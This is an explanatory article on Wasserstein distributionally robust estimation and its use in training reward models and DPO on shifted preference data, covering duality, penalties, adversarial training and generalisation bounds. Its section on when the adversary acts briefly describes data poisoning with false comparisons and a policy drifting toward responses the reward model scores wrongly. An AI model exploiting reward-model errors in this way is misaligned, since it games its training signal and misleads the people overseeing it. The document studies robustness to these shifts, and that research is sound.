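# Wasserstein distributionally robust estimation as a model for training on shifted reward and preference data

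## What is a distributionally robust estimator, and how does it apply to preference data?

A distributionally robust estimator is a rule for choosing a statistical model's parameters so that the model performs as well as possible under the worst data distribution within a set distance of the training sample. The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces that field back to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Statisticians have since used the idea to explain why standard training penalties work. AI researchers have begun to use it when they train language models on human preferences, because the people who supply those preferences are often not the people who later use the model.

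### From the sample to a set of distributions

Write z for one data point and θ for the parameters. The loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts z. Ideally one would choose the θ with the lowest expected loss under the training distribution P*, the unknown distribution that generates the training examples. In practice one has only n examples, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) settles for the θ with the lowest average loss on them:

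min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

For any θ fixed in advance, this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. For the θ that ERM picks, it is biased downward, because ERM chooses θ to minimise it. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, show that the chosen θ's expected loss on new data is at least as high as the lowest attainable expected loss, which is at least as high as the expected minimum of the sample average. The gap between the loss on new data and the minimised sample average is called overfitting, or the optimiser's curse, and it can be large when the data have many dimensions.

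Another gap arises when the new data do not come from P*. Any difference between the training distribution and the distribution met in use is called a distribution shift. The robust approach treats both gaps the same way. It replaces the sample with a set of distributions near the sample, and the aim is to find parameters that perform tolerably under all of them. The choice of parameters therefore depends on how "near" is defined.

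### The Wasserstein distance and the ball

Think of a distribution as a pile of sand that someone has to reshape into another pile. A transport cost c(z, z′) sets the price of turning a unit of mass at z into a unit at z′. Many plans will do the job, and the Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest one:

W(P, Q) = min over π of E_π[c(z, z′)]

where π ranges over all joint distributions whose first coordinate follows P and whose second follows Q.

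Suppose a sample consists of four numbers, 0, 1, 2 and 3, each with a quarter of the mass, and the transport cost is the distance moved. Changing the 3 to a 5 moves a quarter of the mass by two units, so the average move is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if every number increases by 0.5, or if one hundredth of the mass moves from 3 to 53. A distance of 0.5 can therefore mean a small shift in every number or a rare, extreme outlier. The type-2 distance, which is the square root of the least average squared move, distinguishes these cases. It is still 0.5 for the uniform shift, but 1 for the change from 3 to 5 and 5 for the outlier.

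The Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains every distribution within distance δ of the sample. The highest expected loss over the ball is the worst-case risk, and the robust estimate is the θ that minimises it:

min over θ of max over Q in the ball of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)]

This can be read as a game in which the analyst chooses θ, and then an imaginary adversary moves the data points to make the loss as large as possible, keeping the new distribution within Wasserstein distance δ of the original. When δ = 0, the adversary can't move anything and the problem is ERM again. The inner maximum is over infinitely many distributions, but a duality argument often turns it into an ordinary training penalty.

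The radius says how much movement to allow, and the transport cost decides which movements count as small. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe the cost as the place where the analyst encodes knowledge of the task: kinematic distance for a robot arm, say, or distance along the route for navigation. Labelled data need a price for changing the label too. For logistic regression, where each example has a feature vector x and a label t of +1 or −1, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, use

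c = ‖x − x′‖ + κ |t − t′| / 2

so that flipping a label costs κ. They interpret κ as the analyst's trust in the labels. An infinite κ forbids flips altogether.

Under the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence or Pearson's chi-squared, which compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same point, the adversary can only reweight the examples in the sample, not move them. In the four-number case, it could put more weight on the 3 and less on the 0, but it could never produce a 5. Reweighting can help when the model serves a minority group in the sample badly, because the adversary will raise that group's weight. It can't help a group that no annotator belonged to, because the sample has no examples from that group to reweight. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. Kuhn and colleagues point out that its ball stays on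 the sample points only in a "restricted" version common in the literature. Without the restriction, an adversary with a radius of 0.1 can move a tenth of the mass any distance.

### Preference data and its two losses

A preference dataset consists of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which response is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the PRISM dataset in which someone asks for the name of the South African president. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second, longer answer. Below, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one.

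The standard account of such judgements is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. A reward model is a model that estimates r from the comparisons. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that returns a single number, and they fit it by minimising the loss

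−log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻))

This loss is 0.13 when the model's reward for the preferred response is 2 higher than for the other response, 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, and 2.13 when the preferred response's reward is 2 lower. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, so comparisons can only determine rewards relative to one another.

Developers then use the reward model to train the language model that users will interact with, called the policy π in reinforcement learning. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between π and a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy's responses close to those on which the reward model is accurate.

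Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the two stages. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from the known solution of the penalised problem, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x), which would be very expensive to compute, cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy itself:

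−log σ( β log[π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. Either loss can go into the min-max problem. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) use the DPO loss in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, where each data point z is a whole comparison (the prompt, both responses and the label).

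### Linear reward modelling is logistic regression

Suppose now that the reward is linear, r_θ(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ turns a prompt and a response into a fixed list of numbers. For a language model φ is typically the final hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B. Let d = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) be the difference between the two responses' features. The reward difference is then θ·d, and the loss becomes

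log(1 + exp(−θ·d))

This is the loss of logistic regression with d as the feature vector and +1 as the label. Both labels occur if the two responses are listed in random order, with t = +1 when the annotator prefers the first and t = −1 otherwise. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−t θ·d)), the function that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues analyse. Liu and colleagues call the result "a logistic regression on feature differences". A theorem about robust logistic regression therefore also applies to robust linear reward models, with feature differences in place of features, provided its assumptions still hold.

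The out-of-sample theorem of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues requires data without heavy tails, which holds whenever the features are bounded. A feature that always has the same value for both responses, such as one that reflects only the prompt, cancels out of d, so no number of comparisons can determine its weight. A theorem that requires a single best θ therefore applies only after such features are removed.

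The substitution also changes what κ means. The loss depends only on the product of t and d, so an adversary can reverse a judgement either by flipping the label, at a transport distance of κ, or by moving d to −d, at a transport distance of 2‖d‖. The second distance is close to zero when two responses have nearly the same features. In ordinary classification, an infinite κ expresses complete trust in the labels, but here it still lets the adversary reverse close calls between similar responses. This is arguably right for preference data, since annotators disagree most on close calls.

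DPO has the same form under a stronger assumption. Xu and colleagues prove their theorems for log-linear policies, where π_θ(y | x) is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) for some fixed features ψ. The normalising constant cancels in the comparison, so the DPO loss is a logistic loss in β θ·(ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻)) minus an offset computed from the reference model. If the reference model is also log-linear, with parameters θ_ref, this is ordinary logistic regression for β(θ − θ_ref). Otherwise, the offset remains as a separate term in each comparison, and the classical theorems must be extended before they apply.

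### What the equivalence leaves out

Real reward models do not have fixed features. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume a fixed φ for simplicity, noting in a footnote that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, could keep training φ along with the reward. This matters more for a robust estimator than for an ordinary one. If training changes the features, it also changes the distances between data points, so a ball of radius 0.5 covers different changes to the text at the start of training than at the end. With a deep network, the logistic loss is also no longer convex in θ, so an optimiser is not guaranteed to find the robust estimate.

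Text is also discrete, so an adversary who can add any vector to d will often land on a vector that no pair of responses could produce. Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023) illustrate this in *It's All in the Mix* with a classification problem that has ten samples and one feature, which can only be −1 or +1 and matches the label 80% of the time. When they treated the feature as a real number and used a Wasserstein radius of 0.85, the worst-case distribution put about 6% of its mass on impossible values, with magnitudes between 1.5 and 7.5. As the radius grew, the worst-case loss rose without limit, but it never exceeded 2 when they restricted the feature to its two possible values. In simulations with twenty binary features, predictions on new data generally improved as they treated more of the features as binary. They also prove that with discrete features and a large enough radius, the robust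 problem no longer reduces to ERM plus a penalty.

The upper bound on the loss still holds when the ball contains too many distributions, because the ones that matter are still among them. But the extra distributions make the bound looser, and guarding against shifts that cannot occur reduces the model's accuracy.

The transport cost may be the hardest omission to repair. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation models, lists a transport cost that "may not reflect human similarity" among the limits of robust DPO. Inserting "not" into an answer can reverse its meaning but move its features only a little, while a faithful paraphrase may move them a long way. A theorem about the ball holds whether or not the cost reflects human similarity, but whether the ball contains the shifts that users would care about depends on φ.

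### When the adversary acts

The word "adversary" covers several situations, and the min-max problem describes only one of them. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish errors that arise before the analyst fits the model from errors that arise afterwards.

Contamination occurs when an adversary corrupts the training data before the analyst fits the model, for instance by adding false comparisons to the dataset. The analyst wants to do well under the clean distribution but sees only the corrupted sample, so a ball around that sample is centred on the wrong distribution. Classical robust statistics therefore looks for a nearby distribution that the model fits well, in the hope of undoing the corruption, whereas the min-max problem looks for the nearby distribution that the model fits worst.

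Distribution shift can occur after a model has been fitted to a sound training sample. Users in another country may want different things from an assistant, or an attacker who knows the finished model may write prompts that bring out its errors. In both cases θ is fixed before the shift occurs, as in the minimax game that defines the estimator. Wasserstein robust estimation was made for this case, and its guarantees cover any such shift within the radius.

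Preference training adds a third possibility, in which the shift comes from the policy rather than an outsider. The policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, so the responses being scored drift away from those that annotators compared. Xu and colleagues call this mismatch endogenous, in contrast to exogenous changes such as a drift in what users want. It resembles an attack after fitting because it also depends on θ and tends to favor responses that the reward model scores incorrectly, but it has no preset budget δ. The KL penalty restrains the policy, but it measures departure from the reference model in likelihood ratios. Converting a limit on that departure into a limit on Wasserstein distance requires a further assumption, such as a bound on the distance between the features of any two responses.

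## How does the worst case over a ball become a training penalty?

A duality theorem replaces the maximum over all distributions in the ball with a search over a single number. For linear and logistic regression, the result is exactly the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on the size of the parameters. For other smooth losses, a similar penalty gives a good approximation when the radius is small.

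### Strong duality

For a ball of radius δ, strong duality is the equation

max over Q in the ball of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over z of [ℓ(θ; z) − λ c(z, zᵢ)] }

On the left, the adversary can move the data only up to a fixed limit δ on transport cost. On the right, it can move each example anywhere, but its objective loses λ for each unit of transport cost. The inner maximum is the highest loss it can reach from example zᵢ after subtracting this penalty, and λδ adds back the penalty for using the full limit. The adversary moves the data a long way when λ is low and barely moves them when λ is high. The best λ is the rate at which the worst-case risk rises as δ grows.

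One half of the equation has a short proof. Every distribution in the ball has a transport plan that produces it at an average cost of at most δ. The expected loss under that plan equals the average of ℓ − λc plus λ times the average cost. The first term is at most the average of the inner maxima, and the second is at most λδ. This holds for every distribution in the ball, so each λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

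Proving that the best λ makes the bound exact is harder, but the tutorial by Blanchet and colleagues explains why to expect this result. A transport plan is a table of how much mass moves from each point to each other point, and both the expected loss and the average cost are linear in its entries. With finitely many possible data points, the left-hand side is a linear programme and the right-hand side is its dual. Kuhn and colleagues credit Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and Zhao and Guan, with proofs for the type-1 distance (where the cost is the distance moved) and a finite sample. Blanchet and Murthy, and Gao and Kleywegt, later extended the result to general costs and reference distributions.

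The equation holds under mild conditions: the radius is positive, the average loss is finite, and the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps. The loss need not be convex, so the equation also holds for a neural network, though the inner maximum is then hard to compute.

Both sides can be infinite, however, if the loss grows faster than the transport cost. The adversary can then move a little mass far enough that the added loss exceeds any fixed multiple of the transport cost. Suppose the loss is the squared error, the transport cost is the distance moved, and the error grows by one for each unit of distance. Moving one hundredth of the mass by 50 units has a transport cost of 0.5 and adds about 25 to the average loss. Moving one ten-thousandth by 5,000 units has the same transport cost but adds about 2,500. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao,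 Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) points out that the worst-case risk is finite only if the transport cost grows at least as fast as the loss. A squared loss therefore calls for a transport cost based on squared distance.

### Where the adversary moves the data

The inner maxima also identify the worst-case distribution, when one exists. The adversary moves each example to the point with the highest ℓ(θ; z) − λ c(z, zᵢ). For a smooth loss, this is a point where one more unit of transport cost would add λ to the loss. This rate must be the same for every example that moves, since otherwise the adversary could raise the average loss at the same total transport cost by moving one example less and another further. Examples stay where they are if the loss around them is flat. If two destinations are equally good, the adversary may split an example's mass between them.

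### Linear regression with squared loss

We can work out the full calculation for linear regression. The model predicts y as θ·x, with loss ½(y − θ·x)². The adversary may move the features x but not y, and we measure each move by its squared Euclidean distance. It is then convenient to define the ball with the type-2 Wasserstein distance, so a radius of δ allows an average squared move of up to δ², and λδ² replaces λδ in the dual.

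Write eᵢ = yᵢ − θ·xᵢ for the residual of example i, and r for the root mean squared residual over the sample. Moving xᵢ by a vector Δᵢ changes the residual to eᵢ − θ·Δᵢ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

|θ·Δᵢ| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖Δᵢ‖

with equality exactly when Δᵢ is parallel to θ. Among all moves of length s, the most harmful one therefore lies along the line of θ, in whichever direction makes the residual larger, and it increases the residual's size from |eᵢ| to |eᵢ| + s‖θ‖. The maximum over vectors becomes a maximum over one length:

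max over s ≥ 0 of [½(|eᵢ| + s‖θ‖)² − λs²] = λeᵢ² / (2λ − ‖θ‖²)

The maximum occurs at s = |eᵢ| ‖θ‖ / (2λ − ‖θ‖²). This requires λ to exceed ‖θ‖²/2, because at lower prices the adversary can profit without limit. Averaging over the sample turns eᵢ² into r², which leaves

min over λ of { λδ² + λr² / (2λ − ‖θ‖²) }

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2λ = ‖θ‖² + r‖θ‖/δ, and substituting this value gives

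worst-case risk = ½ (r + δ‖θ‖)²

At this price the adversary moves example i by

Δᵢ = −(δ eᵢ / r) θ/‖θ‖

so the distance is proportional to the residual, and every residual grows by the same percentage. Take two examples with residuals 1 and 7, so that r = 5, and let ‖θ‖ = 2 and δ = 0.5. The ordinary average loss is 12.5. The adversary moves the first example by 0.1 and the second by 0.7, which uses up the budget, since the average squared move is 0.25. The residuals become 1.2 and 8.4, and the average loss rises to 18, as the formula predicts. Most of the budget goes to the example that the model already fits badly.

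Minimising ½(r + δ‖θ‖)² is the same as minimising r + δ‖θ‖, so the robust estimate is a penalised regression whose penalty weight is the radius. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) proved this for a family of norms in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*. If the cost is the square of the largest change in any single feature, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy-Schwarz, and the penalty becomes δ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The resulting estimator is the square-root lasso, an established regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The norm changes because shifting every feature by the same amount has the same cost as shifting only one, so the adversary exploits all the coefficients at once.

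### The gradient penalty for smooth losses

Expanding the square gives ½r² + δr‖θ‖ + ½δ²‖θ‖². The first term is the ordinary average loss. The factor r‖θ‖ in the second has a meaning beyond linear regression. The gradient of the loss with respect to xᵢ is −eᵢθ, whose length is |eᵢ| ‖θ‖, and the root mean square of these lengths is r‖θ‖. Gao and colleagues show that other smooth losses follow the same pattern under the type-2 distance:

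worst-case risk ≈ average loss + δ √( (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇_z ℓ(θ; zᵢ)‖² )

The gradient here measures how fast the loss changes when an example changes. It is taken with respect to the data, whereas training algorithms usually use the gradient with respect to the parameters θ.

The formula comes from applying Cauchy-Schwarz twice. First, a small move of length sᵢ raises the loss on example i by at most gᵢsᵢ, where gᵢ is the length of the gradient, and the adversary achieves this by moving along the gradient. Second, the adversary must divide its budget between examples, keeping the root mean square of the sᵢ at or below δ, so the average of gᵢsᵢ is at most δ times the root mean square of the gᵢ. It reaches this bound by using the whole budget and making each sᵢ proportional to gᵢ. Kuhn and colleagues use this perturbation to prove that the worst-case risk is at least as large as the formula, up to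 smaller terms, and they use duality to prove that it is no larger. Their proof requires that the gradient change at a bounded rate and that the loss grow no faster than the squared distance.

Under these conditions the error is of order δ². In the regression example, the average loss is 12.5, the gradient penalty is 5 and the remainder is 0.5. Statisticians usually shrink the radius in proportion to 1/√n, which makes the penalty of order 1/√n and the error of order 1/n. With 10,000 examples, the penalty is on the order of 0.01 and the error is on the order of 0.0001.

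Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, explain why the radius is chosen to shrink at the rate 1/√n. If it shrinks faster, the robust estimate has the same large-sample behaviour as the ERM estimate. If it shrinks more slowly, the robust estimate approaches the best parameters more slowly than ERM does. The rate therefore comes from sampling error. A radius chosen to cover a real change in users need not shrink as n grows, and if it doesn't, the approximation error may be large.

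### Logistic regression and linear reward models

For logistic regression an exact formula exists under the type-1 distance. The slope of the loss log(1 + exp(−u)) is never steeper than 1, so moving the features by Δ raises the loss by at most ‖θ‖ ‖Δ‖. With an average move of at most δ, the average loss rises by at most δ‖θ‖. The adversary can come as close to this limit as it likes by moving a tiny fraction of the mass very far in the direction that makes the model wrong, where the slope is almost 1. If labels can't change, then

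worst-case risk = average logistic loss + δ‖θ‖

This is norm-penalised logistic regression. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy derive both it and the support vector machine, another standard classifier. Gao and colleagues prove a version of the result that does not require a convex loss.

For a linear reward model, x is the difference d between the features of the two responses, so robust training with a type-1 ball and fixed labels is an ordinary penalised fit. Many developers already use weight decay, which penalises the squared norm. Because the logistic loss is convex, the two penalties produce the same set of nonzero models as their strengths vary. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out comparisons would therefore get no new reward model from the robust formulation, but could interpret the penalty weight as the size of the shift that the model is meant to withstand.

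Under the type-1 distance, no single distribution attains the maximum, and the adversary approaches it with an ever rarer and more distant outlier. Few people would expect preference data to change like this. The type-2 distance penalizes long moves more heavily, so the adversary spreads the shift over many examples. The gradient penalty for a linear reward model is then δ‖θ‖ times the root mean square of the probabilities that the model assigns to the rejected responses. That probability is 0.12 when the preferred response's reward is 2 higher than the other's, and 0.88 when it is 2 lower. The penalty therefore depends mostly on comparisons that the model gets wrong or scores as close, whereas the type-1 penalty, δ‖θ‖, does not depend on the data.

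*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) calls the gap between the worst-case risk and the average loss the "Wasserstein regularizer". For the type-1 distance, this gap is at most δ times the steepest slope of the loss anywhere in the data space. That slope is easy to find for logistic regression, but Kuhn and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard in general, even for some convex losses.

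### What a change of label costs

Both closed forms above rely on an infinite transport cost for changing labels, which excludes every label shift from the ball, however large the radius. A finite cost allows these shifts and changes the penalty.

In linear regression, suppose that changing y costs a times the squared change, which the adversary pays on top of the cost of moving the features. Cauchy-Schwarz now applies to the features and the label together, and the worst-case risk becomes

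½ (r + δ √(‖θ‖² + 1/a))²

With a = 1, the worst case in the numerical example rises from 18 to about 18.7, but the larger ball shrinks the estimate less. The adversary now uses part of its budget to change y, where the damage doesn't depend on θ, so a smaller θ offers less protection. As a grows, the term 1/a goes to zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

For logistic regression, suppose that flipping a label costs κ, as in the cost function of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, and that the radius refers to the type-1 distance. The dual is infinite unless λ is at least ‖θ‖, and at such prices it never pays to move the features, so only flips remain. Let mᵢ be the reward difference in favour of the response that the annotator preferred. Flipping the label raises the logistic loss by exactly mᵢ (from 0.13 to 2.13 when mᵢ = 2), so the adversary gains from a flip only when mᵢ exceeds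 λκ. The worst-case risk is

min over λ ≥ ‖θ‖ of { λδ + average loss + (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, mᵢ − λκ) }

When κ is infinite, the last term disappears and the norm penalty returns. When κ is finite, the last term penalises very large reward differences, and the problem is still convex.

Gao and colleagues defend the infinite cost for tasks such as image classification, where the training labels are correct. The defence is weaker for preference data, where annotators disagree, especially on close calls. But a finite κ represents that disagreement imperfectly, because the adversary gains most by flipping comparisons where the model agrees most strongly with the annotator.

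### Adversarial training

For a deep network neither closed form is available, but the dual still leads to an algorithm. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) fixes the multiplier λ in advance and minimises the average of the inner maxima. At each step the algorithm draws a training example zᵢ and, keeping its label fixed, changes it by gradient ascent to increase ℓ(θ; z) − λ c(z, zᵢ). It then updates θ to reduce the loss on the changed example. The analyst can calculate the radius afterwards, as the average transport cost of the changes, but doesn't choose it directly.

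This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to make it fail. The usual version caps every example's move at the same size, which corresponds to a ball in the type-∞ distance. In the regression example, a cap of 0.5 would let the adversary increase the residuals from 1 and 7 to 2 and 8, for an average loss of 17. The type-2 adversary can raise the average loss to 18 by moving the first example less and the second more.

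How well the algorithm works depends on whether gradient ascent finds the true maximum. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes at a rate of at most L, and λ is greater than L, the penalty term curves downward faster than the loss can curve upward, so the inner problem has a single peak and gradient ascent converges to it quickly. A large λ corresponds to a small radius, so this guarantee covers only modest shifts. With a smaller λ, there may be many peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at one that isn't the highest. For networks with ReLU activations, which have kinks, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, and they recommend smooth activations instead.

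They tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a transport penalty high enough to give the inner problem a single peak for 98% of the training examples. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM in their implementation. All the methods they compared, including ERM, classified at least 99% of unaltered test digits correctly. When an attacker altered the digits slightly, their method made fewer errors than ERM and matched or beat the other forms of adversarial training. It did worse than competing methods against large alterations, where its theory no longer applied.

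For any λ, the exact inner maxima give an upper bound on the worst-case risk. If gradient ascent stops short of a maximum, the calculated value is too low and may fall below the worst-case risk. A low robust loss could then mean either that the model withstands every shift in the ball or that the search missed the harmful ones.

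## What do the out-of-sample guarantees promise?

Under an out-of-sample guarantee, a model's expected loss on new data is, with high probability, no higher than its worst-case risk plus a small remainder. If the new data come from the training distribution, a radius that shrinks like 1/√n is enough for this bound to hold under suitable conditions. If they come from a shifted distribution, the radius must be about as large as the shift, however many examples the developer collects.

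### Coverage

The simplest guarantee is that if the ball contains P*, the worst-case risk is at least as high as the expected loss under P*, because the adversary can choose P*. This holds for every θ and any loss function, so it applies to the robust estimate even though that estimate depends on the sample. The remaining task is to find a radius large enough for the ball to contain P*.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, do this for the type-1 distance. They assume light tails, meaning that the average of exp(‖z‖^a) is finite for some a > 1. The probability that P* lies outside a ball of radius δ ≤ 1 is then at most

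c₁ exp(−c₂ n δ^max(m, 2))

where m is the dimension of the data (the case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula) and the constants depend on m and on the tails. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability α and solving for δ gives

δ = [log(c₁/α) / (c₂n)]^(1/max(m, 2))

When the dimension m is greater than two, the radius shrinks with the sample size n like n^(−1/m). The table below sets log(c₁/α)/c₂ to 1, and its last row uses m = 4,096, the number of features in LLaMA 7B.

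| Dimension | Radius with 10,000 examples | Radius with 1,000,000 examples | Extra data needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 4 times as much |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 16 times |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.87 | about 10^30 times |
| 4,096 | 0.998 | 0.997 | about 10^1233 times |

The true constants differ from row to row, so the table shows how slowly each radius shrinks rather than its actual size.

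The rate is slow because sample points are sparse in high-dimensional space. To turn P* into the sample, every unit of mass must move at least as far as the nearest sample point. Having a point within δ of every location in an m-dimensional cube takes roughly (1/δ)^m points, so with n points the typical distance is about n^(−1/m). The survey *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) confirms that this rate cannot be improved by much. The effective dimension may be lower than the number of features if the data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, but covering even ten dimensions takes a very large number of points.

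A KL ball does worse because it only reweights the sample, so, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note, it contains P* with probability zero if P* has a density. They also find their own Wasserstein radius too conservative in practice, partly because the worst-case risk can exceed the true loss even when P* lies outside the ball.

### A smaller radius for the same bound

This can happen in the linear reward model. With a type-1 ball and fixed labels, the model's worst-case risk is the average logistic loss on the sample plus δ‖θ‖. For a single θ chosen in advance, δ‖θ‖ only has to exceed the amount by which that average falls short of the expected loss.

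Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across 10,000 comparisons. The standard error of the mean loss is then 0.005, and the shortfall exceeds 0.01 only about 2% of the time. If ‖θ‖ = 2, a radius of 0.005 is enough to cover a shortfall of 0.01. A ball that small will almost certainly exclude P* if the feature differences spread out over many dimensions, but the number of dimensions doesn't affect the radius needed here, because the loss depends on each comparison only through the single number θ·d.

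Training chooses θ after seeing the data, however, so the bound must hold for all θ at once. Rui Gao proves such a bound in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. With a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, it holds with high probability that, for every θ,

expected loss under P* ≤ worst-case risk + ε

where ε is of order 1/n, again up to logarithmic factors. The theorem has conditions on the data, the loss and the family of models:

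- **Data.** For some constant τ, the Wasserstein distance from P* to any other distribution Q must be at most √(τ KL(Q‖P*)). For the type-1 distance, this amounts to tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, so bounded data always qualify. The type-2 version is stricter.
- **Loss.** For the type-1 distance, the loss must have a bounded slope in the data and approach its steepest slope far away, as the logistic loss does. For the type-2 distance, its gradient must change at a bounded rate.
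- **Models.** The family must not be too flexible. Gao measures flexibility by how many models it takes to approximate the whole family, or by how closely the losses can match random signs.

For linear models with logistic loss and the type-1 distance, the resulting radius does not depend on the dimension. Suppose that feature differences have length at most 1 and that ‖θ‖ is at most 2. Gao's formulas then give a radius of about 0.12 for 10,000 comparisons, with roughly 98% confidence, and 0.012 for a million, with roughly 97%. The remainder is 0.0006 in the smaller sample. These numbers are the same for ten features as for 4,096. The radius of 0.12 is more than twenty times the 0.005 that sufficed for a single θ, partly because it has to work for every θ at once and partly because the constants are loose.

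Gao's bound for the type-2 distance is weaker. For linear models, the radius is of order √(m/n), which is 0.64 with m = 4,096 features and n = 10,000 comparisons, before constants and logarithmic factors.

### Exact bounds and neural networks

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) show in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* that, under their assumptions, the worst-case risk at a type-2 radius of order 1/√n is an upper bound on the expected loss, with no remainder term. The data must lie in a bounded convex region, and the losses must be twice differentiable with well-behaved derivatives. The average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the data must also stay above a fixed positive number for every model in the family. A linear reward model with θ = 0 fails this condition because its loss does not vary with the data, so the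 family must exclude a neighbourhood of zero.

Their theorem also limits the radius to a little under half of a "critical radius". Each model has a root-mean-square distance from the data to the nearest point where its loss is highest, and the critical radius is the smallest of these distances in the family, up to a constant. At that radius, the adversary can move all the data to where some model does worst. That model's worst-case risk is then its maximum loss, which does not depend on the sample.

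*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) covers text, which does not form a convex region, and ReLU networks, which are not differentiable everywhere. Its exact bound allows discrete data, a separate penalty for flipping a label, and any continuous loss, provided that the data space and the family of models are compact. But its 1/√n rate is for a radius measured in transport cost. If that cost is squared distance, the radius in units of distance is of order n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 for 10,000 examples, compared with 0.01 under the theorem of Azizian and colleagues.

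The required sample size is a bigger obstacle for language models. In Le and Malick's theorem, it grows in proportion to the number of trained parameters, so the guarantee is impractical for a reward model with billions of them. A developer who trains only a final linear layer on fixed features can use Gao's bound instead.

### Choosing the radius by confidence region

Another way to set the radius is to start from the parameters instead of the loss. In their tutorial, Blanchet and colleagues look for the smallest ball that contains at least one distribution for which the true best θ is optimal. That distribution need not be P*.

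Estimating a mean is the simplest case. The sample 0, 1, 2, 3 has mean 1.5. If the true mean is 2, the type-2 radius must be at least 0.5, and 0.5 is enough because adding 0.5 to every number gives a distribution with mean 2. The radius therefore only has to cover the error in the sample mean. For 10,000 draws with standard deviation 1, this error is below 0.02 with 95% probability.

For other smooth convex losses, the analyst starts with the ERM estimate and the covariance of the loss gradients with respect to θ, simulates random sampling errors with that covariance, and calculates how far the data would have to move to cancel each one. The analyst then multiplies each squared distance by n, takes the 95th percentile η, and sets the radius to √(η/n). In large samples, the set of all θ that are optimal for some distribution in the ball then contains the true best θ with about 95% probability.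 Blanchet and colleagues' paper on confidence regions proves that this set, after a technical enlargement, also contains the ERM estimate and a robust estimate.

The recipe assumes a unique best θ and a fixed number of dimensions as n grows. For the square-root lasso, the tutorial extends the recipe to problems with more features than examples. With 10,000 examples, standardised features and normal noise, the penalty weight at 95% confidence is 0.077 for ten features and only 0.12 for 4,096. Statisticians had already derived the same penalty without an adversary.

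A confidence region contains the best parameters with a chosen probability, but it does not bound the loss with that same probability. Most analysts choose the radius by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. According to the tutorial, common versions of cross-validation can fail to find the best parameters even with unlimited data.

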